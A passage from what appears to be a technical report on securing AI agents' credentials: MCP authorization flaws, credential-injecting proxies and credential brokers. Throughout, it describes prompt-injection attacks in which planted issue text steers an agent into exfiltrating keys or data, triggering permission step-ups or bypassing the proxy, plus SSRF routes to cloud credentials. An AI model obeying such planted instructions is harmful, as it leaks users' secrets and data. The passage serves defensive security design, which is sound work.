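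The step-up procedure adds scopes to the set but never removes them. An instruction injected late in the day can therefore make the agent use any permission it has collected since the morning. The rule also includes scopes that the client requested but the user did not grant, so a permission that the user declined may reappear on the next consent page.

An injected instruction can also trigger a step-up. The agent attempts a forbidden operation, the server correctly refuses it, and the user sees a genuine request for more access, with perhaps only a scope name to judge it by. An agent that works overnight has no user to ask. Its client may attempt the step-up or abort, and aborting is safer unless the login service has a strict policy for that client.

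OAuth lets a client request an access token with a narrower scope when it uses a refresh token, and a company can start a new session for each task, but neither happens automatically. The MCP server should also check whether the user may perform the requested operation on the specific item, since a valid `issues:write` scope does not specify which issues the user may change.

### Discovery as a way into the internal network

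During discovery, the client fetches web addresses that it gets from a server it may have no reason to trust. A hostile server can send an address that the client can reach but the attacker can't. This attack is called server-side request forgery, and it is most dangerous when the client runs on a company's own server, inside its network.

A common target is `http://169.254.169.254/`, where cloud machines obtain information about themselves and often temporary credentials. The hostile server gives this address as the location of its metadata. The client requests it and reports an error because the response isn't valid metadata. If the error includes the response and the client sends that error to the hostile server, the attacker gets the credentials. Some cloud services refuse requests without a special header, which blocks the simplest version of this attack. Other targets include router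 pages at `192.168.1.1` and databases on the client's own machine. Even when the attacker receives no content, differences between errors can reveal which internal services exist.

The security researcher Billieres found that a server could make clients built with the Python and TypeScript software development kits (SDKs) for MCP fetch an address of its choosing by sending a 401 response with one crafted header. The maintainers closed his report as a duplicate of one they were already tracking. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package* (2026) records the same weakness in a client for Spring AI, a Java framework, when dynamic registration was turned on.

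Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that the client require HTTPS and refuse private and reserved network addresses. The client should apply the same tests to every redirect, since a harmless-looking address can forward it to an internal one. The client must also connect to the same IP address it tested. Otherwise an attacker can make a domain name point to a safe machine during the test and an internal one a moment later.

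The guidance advises developers not to write their own address filters, because attackers can write IP addresses in unusual forms that such filters miss. A company can instead send the client's discovery traffic through an outgoing proxy that blocks internal destinations. If the company's own login service runs on a private address, a blanket block may cut it off, so the company needs a short list of exceptions.

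The client must accept only web addresses for the login page and open them without a command shell. If it opens a `javascript:` address, an attacker's code may run inside the client, and if it passes the address to a shell, the shell may execute part of the address.

### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

A flaw in the official MCP Python SDK let a hostile server use discovery to steal a client's login credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarizes the maintainers' advisory and the findings of Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw.

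Affected versions did not always check where the MCP server sent them to log in. A hostile server could name the attacker's login service, or supply metadata that named the user's real login service but gave the attacker's token endpoint. The client then sent its client secret, authorization code and PKCE verifier to the attacker, who could present them to the real service and receive a valid token.

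In the interactive case the user still had to sign in, but Cycode found that the sign-in page was genuine, so the user saw nothing suspicious. Cycode demonstrated the complete exchange in a test. The resulting token carried whatever permissions the application had, and the stolen client secret worked until somebody changed it.

The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and is fixed in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for clients that log in without a person and 6.5 for those that need a person to sign in. An application is exposed only if it uses the SDK's own OAuth components over HTTP and can connect to a server it does not fully control. The flaw does not affect MCP servers, clients that connect over stdio or applications that supply tokens themselves.

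An unattended client, such as the overnight issue-sorter, needs a new setting as well as the update. For `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". That setting names the login service the credentials belong to. Without it, the client still follows the MCP server's directions. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default, so a developer may never see it.

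Developers should also delete stored client registrations once, because older ones are not tied to a login service. If a client may have connected to a hostile server, the client's operator needs to replace its secret and revoke its tokens.

The weakness was known by early 2026, when Billieres described missing issuer checks and reported that Anthropic had confirmed his analysis. A public proposal to make the checks mandatory was already open. On 31 July, three days after the new specification's date, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) reported that the SDK performed no issuer validation. The release notes for the fixed versions listed the checks on 7 September.

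GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) lists two related client faults in the same SDK. If an MCP server redirected the client to another host, the client sent that host its custom headers, including any API key in them. The client also fetched addresses that a server had placed in a tool's output schema, which is used to check the tool's results. A hostile server could therefore make the client contact an internal address or read a local file.

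### How the rules have changed

MCP's authorization rules have changed with every revision of the specification. Trail of Bits says OAuth 2.1 was added in March 2025. Duende Software (2026), which makes software for building login services, counts six changes in the July 2026 revision that tighten authorization.

| Revision | Main changes in authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Introduced a login procedure based on OAuth 2.1 |
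| June 2025 | Made the MCP server a resource server, separate in role from the login service; added protected resource metadata and the `resource` parameter |
| November 2025 | Added Client ID Metadata Documents, scope guidance in the 401 response and wider support for login-service discovery |
| July 2026 | Added issuer checks and tied client credentials to the service that issued them; deprecated dynamic registration; clarified discovery, refresh tokens and the accumulation of scopes |

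Descope, a company that sells login services, warns that security guides written for earlier revisions of the MCP specification are now wrong on several details. A product that claims to support MCP authorization may also follow an older revision, as version 1.29.0 of the Python SDK did.

### What the protocol leaves open

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a developer can publish a server that answers every caller and still conform to the protocol. Extensions for other ways to authorize clients, such as letting a company's identity system manage access centrally, are also optional.

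Much of the security depends on decisions outside the specification, which leaves the internal workings of the login service to its operator. The specification requires secure token storage but cannot ensure that the agent cannot access the client's token file. The access token is also still a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it.

The July 2026 revision can be criticized for moving work to implementers. Clients have to validate the issuer, keep credentials for different login services separate and track the scopes they have requested. The Python flaw shows what can happen when they don't. Even after the update, some applications are safe only if a developer notices that they need one more setting.

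A client that always required `iss` could not log in to a service that does not send it, which is a reason to introduce the issuer check gradually. The maintainers expect to require the parameter in a future revision and encourage developers to send and check it now to ease the transition. In the meantime, clients must compare it with the expected issuer whenever it is present. Clients must do some of the checking whatever the protocol requires, because only the client has a record of the intended login service.

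The criticism applies more strongly to how software has handled the transition. A few SDKs serve very many applications, so their maintainers can enforce a check with far less work than each application's developer can. An SDK that refused to send unattended credentials without a named issuer would break some existing programs, but the developers would see the failure and could fix it with one setting. The 1.30.0 release instead lets those programs keep running with the weakness, with only a warning that most developers will not see.

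## Proxies that add the key to outgoing requests

Developers have to write an MCP server's narrow tools for each service, and the agent can use only the functions those tools provide. Coding agents do much of their work with ordinary programs such as `git`, `curl` and GitHub's command-line tool `gh`, which are built to read a key and send it themselves. A credential proxy lets the agent keep using these programs without giving them the real key.

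### One request, before and after

Suppose the company takes the GitHub token out of the issue-sorting agent's environment and sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` to `placeholder-7f3a`, a string that gives access to nothing. The agent decides that issue 42 reports a bug and runs a command to label it. The command sends this request:

```
POST /repos/example/app/issues/42/labels
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a

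{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

GitHub receives this one:

```
POST /repos/example/app/issues/42/labels
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer REAL-GITHUB-TOKEN

{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

The proxy must identify which agent sent a request before it changes the `Authorization` header. In OneCLI, an open-source credential proxy, each agent logs in to the proxy with a separate header, `Proxy-Authorization`, according to Fishner's *How OneCLI Secures AI Agent API Keys Without Code Changes*, a post promoting the product. The proxy then looks for a rule that matches the request's host and path. The rule names a stored credential and the header it belongs in. The proxy decrypts the credential, writes it into that header and forwards the request. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy.

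The agent's login to the proxy is also a secret, and the agent's programs need access to it. In Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, this login is a short-lived token that cannot be used to read stored keys. Anyone who steals the token and can reach the proxy could still send requests with it, so Infisical advises customers to open the proxy's port only to the machines that run agents. *Secure Access Control for AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) describes another method, used by Onyx Craft, an agent platform whose maker published the article. Onyx Craft's proxy recognizes each sandbox by its network address and refuses requests from unknown addresses.

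The design is older than its use with agents. The hosting company Fly.io built a proxy called the tokenizer to keep other companies' API keys out of its main web application, as Ben Toews described in *Tokenized Tokens* (2023). The application stored each key encrypted and sent it with the request. Only the tokenizer had the private key to decrypt it, so an attacker who took over the application would find no readable keys there.

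Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, released a proxy for agents called Agent Vault in April 2026 and a commercial successor, Agent Proxy, in July. Infisical claimed in its announcement, *Agent Proxy*, that Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare had adopted the same general design. It has since deprecated Agent Proxy and replaced it with a new product, also called Agent Vault. Customers can still use their existing Agent Proxy services but can't create new ones.

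### Changing an encrypted request

Almost all of these requests travel over HTTPS, which encrypts them with the TLS protocol. An ordinary web proxy opens a connection to the host the program specifies, such as `api.github.com`, and relays the encrypted data without decrypting it, so it can read the destination but not the contents. A credential proxy has to change a header inside the encrypted data, so it must be the endpoint of the program's encrypted connection and open another to the host.

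The agent's program would normally reject this, because it requires a certificate proving that it has reached GitHub. The company therefore gives the proxy its own certificate authority, which can sign certificates, and sets up the sandbox to trust it. When the program tries to connect to `api.github.com`, the proxy creates a certificate for that name and signs it. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the proxy can decrypt and edit. The proxy then opens a second TLS connection to the real GitHub, checks GitHub's certificate as usual, and sends the edited request.

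The check on the second connection stops an attacker who can divert the proxy's traffic from posing as GitHub and collecting the real token. Varlock, a secrets manager for developers that includes a credential proxy, adds a secret only after verifying the service's certificate against public certificate authorities. It refuses to add one to an unencrypted request, according to Varlock's *Credential proxy*. Infisical's Agent Proxy does add credentials to unencrypted requests for internal services, but Infisical advises keeping those services on the same trusted network as the proxy.

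Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority. Infisical's shared proxy never holds the main key, which stays on Infisical's server. The proxy gets a seven-day intermediate certificate and uses it to sign 24-hour certificates for individual hosts. The version for a user's own computer creates a local authority. On macOS, according to Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy*, it adds this authority to the user's login keychain so that programs that consult the keychain accept its certificates. Programs outside the sandbox may then trust the authority too, so its private key is worth protecting even when no agent is running.

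Interception also lets the proxy read everything it decrypts, including source code, customer records and, if the model's own API calls pass through it, the whole conversation. Varlock limits this by decrypting only traffic to hosts that have a rule and passing the rest through untouched. OneCLI's hosted version decrypts traffic on the vendor's machines, so customers have to trust the vendor with the contents of requests as well as the keys.

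Some programs will not accept the proxy's certificate. Claude Code, `curl`, Python and Node.js can be set to trust a new certificate authority through environment variables, which Infisical's software sets. On macOS, `gh` and most other programs written in Go use the operating system's list of trusted authorities instead, so they fail if the user declines to add the new authority there. A program that accepts only one particular certificate for a service will fail regardless of what Infisical sets. Varlock's proxy also supports only HTTP/1.1 on hosts that have a rule, so gRPC and WebSockets, two common ways to keep a connection open for many messages, do not work there.

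NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, handles model calls without impersonating a public host. The agent sends them to `https://inference.local`, a name that belongs to OpenShell's own router, which removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, a marketing page, claims that agents never see real API keys, but the details it gives cover only model calls. For other services, NVIDIA documents the more usual arrangement, in which the sandbox holds placeholders and OpenShell replaces them with real credentials in outgoing HTTP requests.

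### Three ways to apply the credential

With header injection, the proxy sets the header regardless of what the agent sent. The agent needs no placeholder, and the proxy overwrites any key the agent makes up. According to Infisical, this covers most APIs. It also works for Basic authentication, an older scheme in which a header carries a user name and password joined and encoded as base64, because the proxy can do the encoding itself. The weakness is that the proxy adds the credential to every request matching the rule, including any the program meant to send anonymously.

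Header injection doesn't work when a service expects its key elsewhere in the request. Telegram's API, for instance, takes the token as part of the URL. Some programs also won't start without a key, and Infisical has found that agents often won't attempt a request unless they have something that looks like one.

Placeholder substitution deals with both problems. The agent receives a dummy value, which the proxy finds in the outgoing request and replaces with the real key. NVIDIA's examples show OpenShell doing this in Telegram's address, in the `key` parameter of a Google request, and in the `api_key` field in the body of a request to Tavily, a search service. Some client libraries check a key's format before sending anything, so the placeholder may have to begin with the same letters as a real key.

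The proxy must not replace the placeholder everywhere it appears. Suppose an agent can send email through a mail service and holds a placeholder for that service's key. An attacker could steer the agent into emailing them the placeholder. Because the mail service is a permitted destination, a proxy that replaced every placeholder would put the real key in the message, and the service would deliver it to the attacker. Keys can also be exposed without an attacker, because agents routinely quote their environment variables in the conversation they send to the model's provider. If the proxy replaced the provider's placeholder there, the model would receive its own API key.

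Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* addresses this by limiting where the proxy can substitute the key for its placeholder. By default, the proxy does this only in headers, excluding those that services commonly log or forward, such as `Cookie` and `User-Agent`. To use a key in the request body, the developer has to name the field. The proxy makes one replacement in each permitted place and blocks the request if the placeholder appears there twice. Elsewhere, it usually leaves the placeholder unchanged and records that it found one.

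Request signing suits services that never receive the secret. The client and the service both know it, and the client uses it to compute a code from the request:

`signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, timestamp + method + path + body)`

The service repeats the calculation and compares the results. HMAC is designed so that nobody can produce the right signature without the secret, and changing any signed part of the request makes the signature wrong. Substitution fails because the request doesn't contain the placeholder, only a useless signature that the agent's program computed from the placeholder. The proxy has to discard that signature and compute a new one after making all its other changes.

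Amazon's cloud services use a more elaborate scheme called Signature Version 4. Varlock supports it through a plugin that reads the region and service from the agent's invalid signature and signs the request again with the real key. The developer can restrict the plugin to named services, such as file storage.

Signing protects the key better than substitution if the service repeats a request in an error message, because the agent sees a signature for one request instead of a key that works for all of them. Varlock instead describes signing as a stronger boundary because the agent can't produce a valid request without the secret. That argument is weaker, since an agent behind a header-injecting proxy can't either, as Varlock acknowledges in discussing Basic authentication.

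| How the service takes the credential | Header injection | Placeholder substitution | Request signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a plain header | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Basic authentication | Yes | No, because encoding hides the placeholder | Not needed |
| Key in the address or body | No | Yes, in named places | Not needed |
| Signed cloud request | No | No | Yes |
| Database login or SSH | No | No | No |

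A database such as PostgreSQL has its own protocol, with a login exchange that an HTTP proxy can't edit. Infisical sells a separate gateway for databases and servers. It opens a port on the agent's machine and logs in to the database at the far end, so the agent connects without a password. For `git`, which can use SSH or HTTPS, Infisical advises using HTTPS and letting the proxy supply the token.

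### Tying each key to a destination

Suppose an attacker plants an issue that leads the agent to send its GitHub placeholder to `collector.example`, a site the attacker runs. If the company has restricted the token to `api.github.com`, the proxy finds no matching rule and either blocks the request or forwards the placeholder, which is useless to the attacker. Without a host rule, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token and send it to the attacker's site.

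Fly.io had to solve this problem for its tokenizer. An attacker who controlled the web application could not decrypt a stored key, but could send it through the proxy to a service that echoed the request, and read the key in the reply. The fix, described in the tokenizer's instructions on pkg.go.dev (a directory of Go software), is to include a list of allowed hosts in the secret before encrypting it. The application handles the encrypted secret but cannot edit the list.

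A host rule needs to be as exact as the service allows. A pattern such as `*.example.com` is safe only if one organization controls every name it covers. On a hosting platform where customers choose their own subdomains, such a pattern would let a stranger register a name and receive the key. The proxy should also apply the rule to the host it actually connects to, whose certificate it has checked, because the agent writes the rest of the request and can put any name in it.

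A proxy should either return redirects to the client or check its rules again before following each one. Suppose GitHub redirects a request to `files.example.net`. If the proxy returns the redirect, the client can send a new request, to which the proxy adds nothing because none of its rules gives the new host the GitHub token. The key would leak only if the proxy followed the redirect itself and kept the header it had already filled in. If the rules depend on the path, a redirect to a different path on the same host needs the same check.

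Host rules don't protect the key when a permitted service sends it back. Some test pages and error messages repeat the headers they received, and the agent can read the real key in the reply. A service may also store a key that arrived in the request body and return it later, when the agent asks for the saved record.

Varlock's proxy searches replies for the secrets it has just sent and changes them back to placeholders. It finds only exact copies and the encoded form used in Basic authentication, and it does not search compressed replies or replies larger than 2 MB. Varlock presents the search as an additional precaution and advises developers to tie a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it. A company can often get better protection by blocking the test page or endpoint that echoes requests back.

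If the agent uses its permitted access to ask a service for a second API key, the proxy won't catch the new key in the reply by searching for the first one. An attacker who gets the new key can use the service without going through the agent or the proxy. The company should block requests that create keys and, where the service allows it, use a credential that has no permission to create them.

OAuth produces new secrets in ordinary use. If the agent's own program exchanges a refresh token for an access token, the proxy can hide the refresh token and client secret from the program, but the reply contains a working access token. According to Desai, Onyx Craft's proxy makes the exchange itself, so the new token never enters the sandbox. Fly.io built a second program, the SSOkenizer, for the first login. It completes the OAuth procedure, encrypts the resulting token and gives the web application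 only the encrypted version, which works only through the tokenizer.

A rule that names only `api.github.com` lets the agent use everything the token permits there. The company could instead allow the issue-sorter to make only GET requests for issues in the public repository and POST requests that add labels. The proxy would then refuse a planted request for a file in the private repository, but an attacker could still make the agent apply the wrong labels.

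OneCLI, varlock and Infisical's Agent Vault can all restrict requests by path, and varlock and Agent Vault can also restrict them by method. Varlock's examples attach a Stripe payment key to a host and block refunds and payouts. A list of forbidden operations misses any that the developer forgot or that Stripe adds later, so a list of permitted ones is safer. Varlock's strict mode supports this by blocking every request that no rule allows.

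Path rules work only if the proxy and the service interpret paths the same way. A path can have several equivalent spellings, and a rule that recognizes only one will miss the others. Varlock converts each path to a standard form before matching, sends that form to the service, and rejects ambiguous paths. Its matching is case-sensitive, so if a service ignores case, a developer who blocks a path must cover every capitalization the service accepts or use strict mode.

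With GraphQL, a query language that many services accept, the method and path show very little about what a request does, because reading and deleting data can both be POST requests to the same address. Onyx Craft's proxy reads the operation from the request body instead.

Hartman (2026), who proposes a design for managing agents' credentials in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, objects that a proxy must understand the request format of every service it handles. Fly.io claimed that the tokenizer had the advantage of needing no special code for each service. Fly.io is right about adding a key, since the proxy needs to know only the host and where the key goes. Hartman's objection applies to limiting what the key can do, because someone has to know which requests read data, change it or return new secrets, and keep that knowledge up to date as the service changes.

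### Closing every other route

Companies usually direct an agent's programs to the proxy by setting the environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY`, but this is only a convention, and a program can ignore it. Infisical acknowledges that, in its shared Agent Proxy, nothing forces such a program's traffic through the proxy.

A program that connects directly does not get the GitHub token, because the sandbox holds only a placeholder, but it does avoid the proxy's host rules and log. Hostile code could use such a connection to send out source code, customer data or other secrets it finds in the sandbox. If the code finds a second working copy of the GitHub token, it can call GitHub without any of the limits the company set.

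In the CB4A draft, Hartman calls this danger broker bypass and rates its severity as high. In his scenario, the agent uses credentials that it received earlier or finds in an environment variable, a configuration file or another program's memory. He draws on experience with cloud access security brokers, which companies place between their staff and cloud services. These brokers work better when the network blocks direct access than when each device has to route its own traffic correctly. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, is the draft's only author. The draft is a proposal and has no standing as an internet standard.

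The sandbox must be able to connect to the proxy and nothing else. Anthropic's deployment guidance describes a container with no network, which reaches an outside proxy through a Unix socket. Anthropic notes that direct connections and domain name lookups both fail inside it. Blocking lookups matters because a program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. Programs that use the proxy don't need to look up names, because the proxy can do it for them.

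In Onyx Craft, a firewall inside the sandbox blocks all outgoing IPv4 and IPv6 traffic except connections to the proxy's address and port. Code that gained administrator rights in the sandbox might change that firewall, so a rule in Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers, enforces the same limit from outside.

Infisical's local version relies on the operating system's sandbox. On Linux it normally gives the agent a private network with no outside connection, but if the system doesn't permit one, it prints a warning and lets the agent use the computer's network. Requests then go through the proxy only if the agent's programs send them there. The warning may go unread during an overnight run, so an unattended agent should not start without the private network.

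Once all traffic goes through the proxy, the sandbox can reach whatever the proxy can reach. The proxy therefore has to block requests to internal addresses, including the one cloud machines use to fetch temporary credentials, unless the company has specifically allowed them. It also needs a policy for public sites that have no rule. Varlock and Infisical's Agent Proxy both let such requests through by default without adding a credential, so that agents can read documentation and install packages. This protects the company's keys but lets the agent send data to any website. Allowing only listed sites prevents most of this, but the list has to be updated whenever an agent needs a new site.

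Infisical's local proxy doesn't log requests by default. If the user turns on the request log, it still omits requests to sites without a rule unless the user also selects more detailed logging. An investigator would need records of those requests to find out where stolen data went.

Real secrets also have to stay out of the agent's reach on its own machine. Varlock warns that its proxy runs under the same user account as the agent and does not isolate files, memory or other programs unless the user adds a sandbox. Infisical's local sandbox blocks common credential files and removes environment variables whose names contain words such as `TOKEN`, `SECRET` or `PASSWORD`. These measures would miss `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a database password, and a secret in a file within the project folder. For shared use, Infisical recommends running the proxy on a separate machine.

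### Delay, failure and testing

A proxy delays every request. Hartman rates the delay as high but gives no measurements. Infisical recommends placing the proxy on the same private network as the agents. Its Agent Proxy keeps keys and permissions in memory after an agent's first request, so later requests don't wait for a lookup. The proxy checks for changes every 60 seconds by default, so an agent can keep using a key for up to a minute after an administrator withdraws its permission.

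If the proxy fails, every agent that depends on it loses access to the services it reaches through the proxy. Infisical allows several copies to run at once, which reduces this risk but puts the keys in the memory of more machines, where an intruder might reach them. The copies check for changes independently, so for up to a minute after someone replaces a key, one copy may send the old value while another sends the new one.

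The claims about the products' compatibility and secrecy come from their makers, but a company can test them with a fake key and its own service that records what it receives. The service should receive the fake key only in requests whose paths and methods the rules allow. The company can then have the service return the key in a reply, compress its reply, redirect the client and issue a second fake key. After each attempt, it can search the sandbox and the agent's context for both keys. A network test should confirm that programs cannot connect without the proxy. Running the agent's usual programs through the same setup will show which ones reject the certificate and how much time the proxy adds.

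## Brokers that issue, store and withdraw credentials

A proxy can add a key only if someone has already stored it and decided which agents may use it. With one agent and two services, an engineer can do this by hand. A company with hundreds of agents acting for different employees needs software called a credential broker. The broker checks which agent is asking, decides what access it gets, issues or applies the credential, and withdraws it later.

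Hartman's CB4A draft of March 2026 describes the parts of a broker in detail. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The IETF's page still showed only the first version in late August, and no successor seems to have followed. Sweeney (2026) calls CB4A the closest existing design to the one proposed in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, a separate July draft that does not replace CB4A. Sweeney also mentions several dozen other individual drafts on agents' identity or delegation, so CB4A is best read as one clear proposal among many.

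### From request to token

Suppose the issue-sorting agent has to post its summary in the Slack channel `#engineering`. In CB4A, this takes five steps.

1. **Identity.** A program called SPIRE checks the machine and the agent's process, then issues a certificate that names the user and the session. The certificate lasts an hour by default. The agent cannot renew it and has to go through the check again.
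2. **Request.** The agent sends a signed form that states the service, the action, the channel, the permission it needs and for how long. Hartman's example asks for 60 seconds.
3. **Decision.** The policy component compares the form with the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It can refuse the request, narrow the permission or refer the request to a person. It signs its decision and has no access to any key.
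4. **Delivery.** The delivery component accepts only signed decisions. It fetches the long-lived key from the vault, an encrypted store, uses it to obtain a short-lived token for the agent, and erases the key from its memory.
5. **Log.** The broker records the request, the decision and the token's permissions in storage where neither component can change earlier entries.

The certificate identifies the process making the request but doesn't show whether instructions planted in an issue have influenced that process, so the policy component still has to evaluate the request itself.

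The form also includes the agent's reason for the request. Hartman forbids the policy component to use this reason, because an agent steered by an attacker could write whatever is most likely to get the request approved. He concludes that no risk remains if developers follow this rule. But when the broker refers a request to a person, that person sees the reason, so an attacker can still use it to mislead them.

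### Keeping the decision apart from the key

The policy component reads forms that an attacker may have influenced, so it is more exposed to hostile input than the delivery component. Because the two are separate, an attacker who breaks into the policy component finds no long-lived keys to copy, but can still sign approvals that the delivery component will accept and issue tokens for.

An attacker who takes over the delivery component can fetch whatever the vault allows that component to read, despite the rule that the component must not make decisions. The vault would offer more protection if it checked the signed decision itself before releasing a key.

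Hartman also describes a version for one person's computer that combines delivery and vault access in a single program, and considers its trust model identical to that of a large company's deployment. As with local MCP servers, this is true only if the agent's account can't read the broker's files or memory.

If the policy component, the delivery component, the vault or the log stops working, the broker issues no credentials. In an emergency, two people acting together can bypass the policy component, for 30 minutes by default, and the log still records what they do. Without this override, staff under pressure may build their own that nobody monitors.

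### Three ways to give an agent access

Hartman compares three models. In the first, the broker makes the call itself, like the credential proxies already described. In the second, it obtains a short-lived token and gives it to the agent, which then calls the service directly. In the third, it gives the agent the real long-lived key and revokes it after the task.

| | Broker makes the call | Broker issues a short-lived token | Broker hands over the real key |
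|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent never holds a credential for the service | The agent holds a working token until it expires | The agent holds the real key until revocation succeeds |
| Delay | An extra network hop on every call | One exchange for each token | None during calls |
| Compatibility | Any API, if the broker can handle its requests | Only services that issue short-lived tokens | Any API, but safe only if the broker can revoke the key |
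| Points of failure | An outage stops every call | An outage stops new tokens, and agents lose access as old ones expire | A failed revocation leaves the key working indefinitely |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, and lists only the proxy as a single point of failure. With 60-second tokens, that list is too short, because every agent loses access within a minute if any of the broker's four essential parts fails. An agent that needs continuous access for eight hours also needs 480 tokens, so the delay from issuing a token recurs every minute.

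The service limits which credentials the broker can obtain. Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and GitHub all issue temporary ones. GitHub can restrict its temporary tokens to chosen repositories, so the issue-sorter's token could work for the public repository alone. But these tokens last an hour, and Amazon's temporary keys last at least 15 minutes, so a broker can't get a 60-second credential from either.

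Giving the agent the real key is the weakest model, and Hartman advises against it for new connections. If several programs share the key, revoking it after one agent's task cuts off the others. An attacker who has the key before it is revoked may use it to create a second key, which the scheduled revocation will not disable.

### How much a short life helps

A 90-day key lasts 7,776,000 seconds. A 60-second token is usable for a tiny fraction of that time:

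`60 / (90 × 24 × 60 × 60) = 1 / 129,600`

Short lifetimes matter most when a credential leaks and someone finds it later. A 60-second token in last week's log is useless to a thief, but GitGuardian found in retests that long-lived keys often still work years after they leak.

The harm does not shrink by a factor of 129,600 if the thief is a program that uses the token immediately. Suppose an attack needs `d` seconds to finish, does its damage at a steady rate, and begins with `T` seconds left on the credential. Then

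`share of the damage done = min(1, T / d)`

A script that can copy the private repository in 20 seconds can finish with either the 60-second token or the 90-day key. An attack that needs ten minutes is only a tenth complete when one 60-second token expires. But an attacker who is still steering the agent can have it request another token, which the broker will issue if the rules allow it. The attacker may also use the first minute to create a new key or add an account that keeps working after the token expires.

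Limits on what a token can do, and how often, restrict a fast attack more directly than a short lifetime does. In Sweeney's design the broker makes the calls, so it can count them. One example gives an agent access to a single folder, limits responses to 10 MB and allows at most ten calls, even if a script makes them all within a second. Sweeney recommends tokens that last 15 minutes, much longer than in Hartman's example, but the design still limits a fast attack more tightly.

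Short token lifetimes also make up for slow revocation. A service may cache its earlier acceptance of a token, or check only the token's signature and expiry, so it can keep accepting the token after the broker has withdrawn it. Hartman concludes that some delay is unavoidable when agents call such services directly. A broker that makes the calls itself can stop using a key as soon as it receives notice of the withdrawal. Sweeney also wants the broker to cancel every token derived from the withdrawn approval, including those that one agent has passed to another.

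### Binding a token to a key pair

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, makes a stolen token useless to a thief who does not also have the client's private key.

1. The agent's software generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and sends the public key with its request for a token.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the software signs a short proof with the private key. The proof names the request's method and web address and carries a unique ID.
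4. The service checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the proof was made for this request. It should also refuse a proof it has seen before.

DPoP helps if the token leaks without the private key, such as in a log of request headers. It fails if hostile code in the sandbox can copy both the token and the key, as Hartman acknowledges. Storing the key in hardware can prevent the code from copying it, but the code may still be able to get the agent's software to sign a request. The software will also sign a call that a planted issue steers the agent into making.

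### Should the agent hold a token at all?

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that Hartman's recommendation is backward and that most companies should have the broker make the calls. Posta works on agentgateway, an open-source gateway with a commercial version from Solo that implements this model, so he has an interest in its adoption.

He points out that DPoP works only if the login service issues a token bound to a key and the service that receives the token checks the proof every time. Otherwise, the token is an ordinary bearer token. He says nobody checks GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys or the great majority of OAuth tokens for hosted software this way, though he gives no survey to support the claim about OAuth tokens. He also objects that even when a service does check, a short-lived token is still a reusable secret inside a program that an attacker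 may be controlling.

Hartman concedes much of this in his rules. Where a service does not support DPoP, he has the broker's proxy check the proof and then add the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services support DPoP, this exception covers most calls. GitHub's temporary tokens, one of Hartman's examples for the short-lived model, are bearer tokens. The draft's minimum version also leaves out DPoP, so a company that started with it would give its agents tokens that work for anyone who obtains them.

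Short-lived tokens still have advantages over a proxy, despite Posta's argument. A proxy has to carry all the data, which is a burden for large transfers, and some programs and protocols don't work through one. GitHub also enforces a token's restrictions itself, so they don't depend on a proxy interpreting each request correctly.

The client in Posta's design has a login token for the gateway, and a thief who can reach the gateway may be able to use it to make calls with the stored credentials, so his claim that nothing on the agent's side is worth stealing goes too far. DPoP is practical on the connection between client and gateway because the company can choose both the issuer and the gateway. Sweeney requires it there. The agent has a DPoP-bound token that works only at the broker, and the broker calls the service.

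A company can combine a proxy with short-lived tokens. The broker can obtain a temporary GitHub token for the public repository and keep it in the proxy. The agent then holds no credential that GitHub accepts, GitHub enforces the restriction to one repository, and a token stolen from the proxy expires within an hour. For the issue-sorter, this is better than either model alone. Giving tokens directly to agents makes sense mainly where a proxy can't carry the traffic.

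### Storing each user's consent

A broker can't always create a suitable token from a company key. If an agent acts for Alice on GitHub with her permissions, GitHub requires her to approve this in a browser. Posta describes how agentgateway handles this approval.

Alice first signs in to the gateway through her company's login service. When her agent makes its first GitHub call, the gateway has no GitHub token for her, so it refuses the call and returns a web address where she can give consent. Once she approves access on GitHub's own page, the gateway stores her access and refresh tokens under her identity and the service's name. On later calls, it looks up her token and adds it to the request.

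The gateway has to make sure the person who gives consent is the one whose agent asked for it. Otherwise an attacker could send Alice the consent link from their own session and have her token stored under the attacker's name.

An overnight agent can't wait for Alice to open a browser, so she has to consent in advance, and the stored token remains available while she is away. To withdraw access, someone has to revoke the token at GitHub, because deleting the gateway's copy doesn't stop GitHub from accepting any other copy.

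All these tokens end up in one database, which Posta acknowledges is a high-value target. Agentgateway uses SQLite by default and loses the stored tokens when its controller restarts, so a production system needs a persistent database such as PostgreSQL.

### Letting the company approve access

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) replaces each user's consent with a decision by the company. Alice signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. The identity provider follows an administrator's policy and issues a signed statement about her for the service the agent needs. That service's authorization server accepts the statement and issues an access token without showing Alice a consent page.

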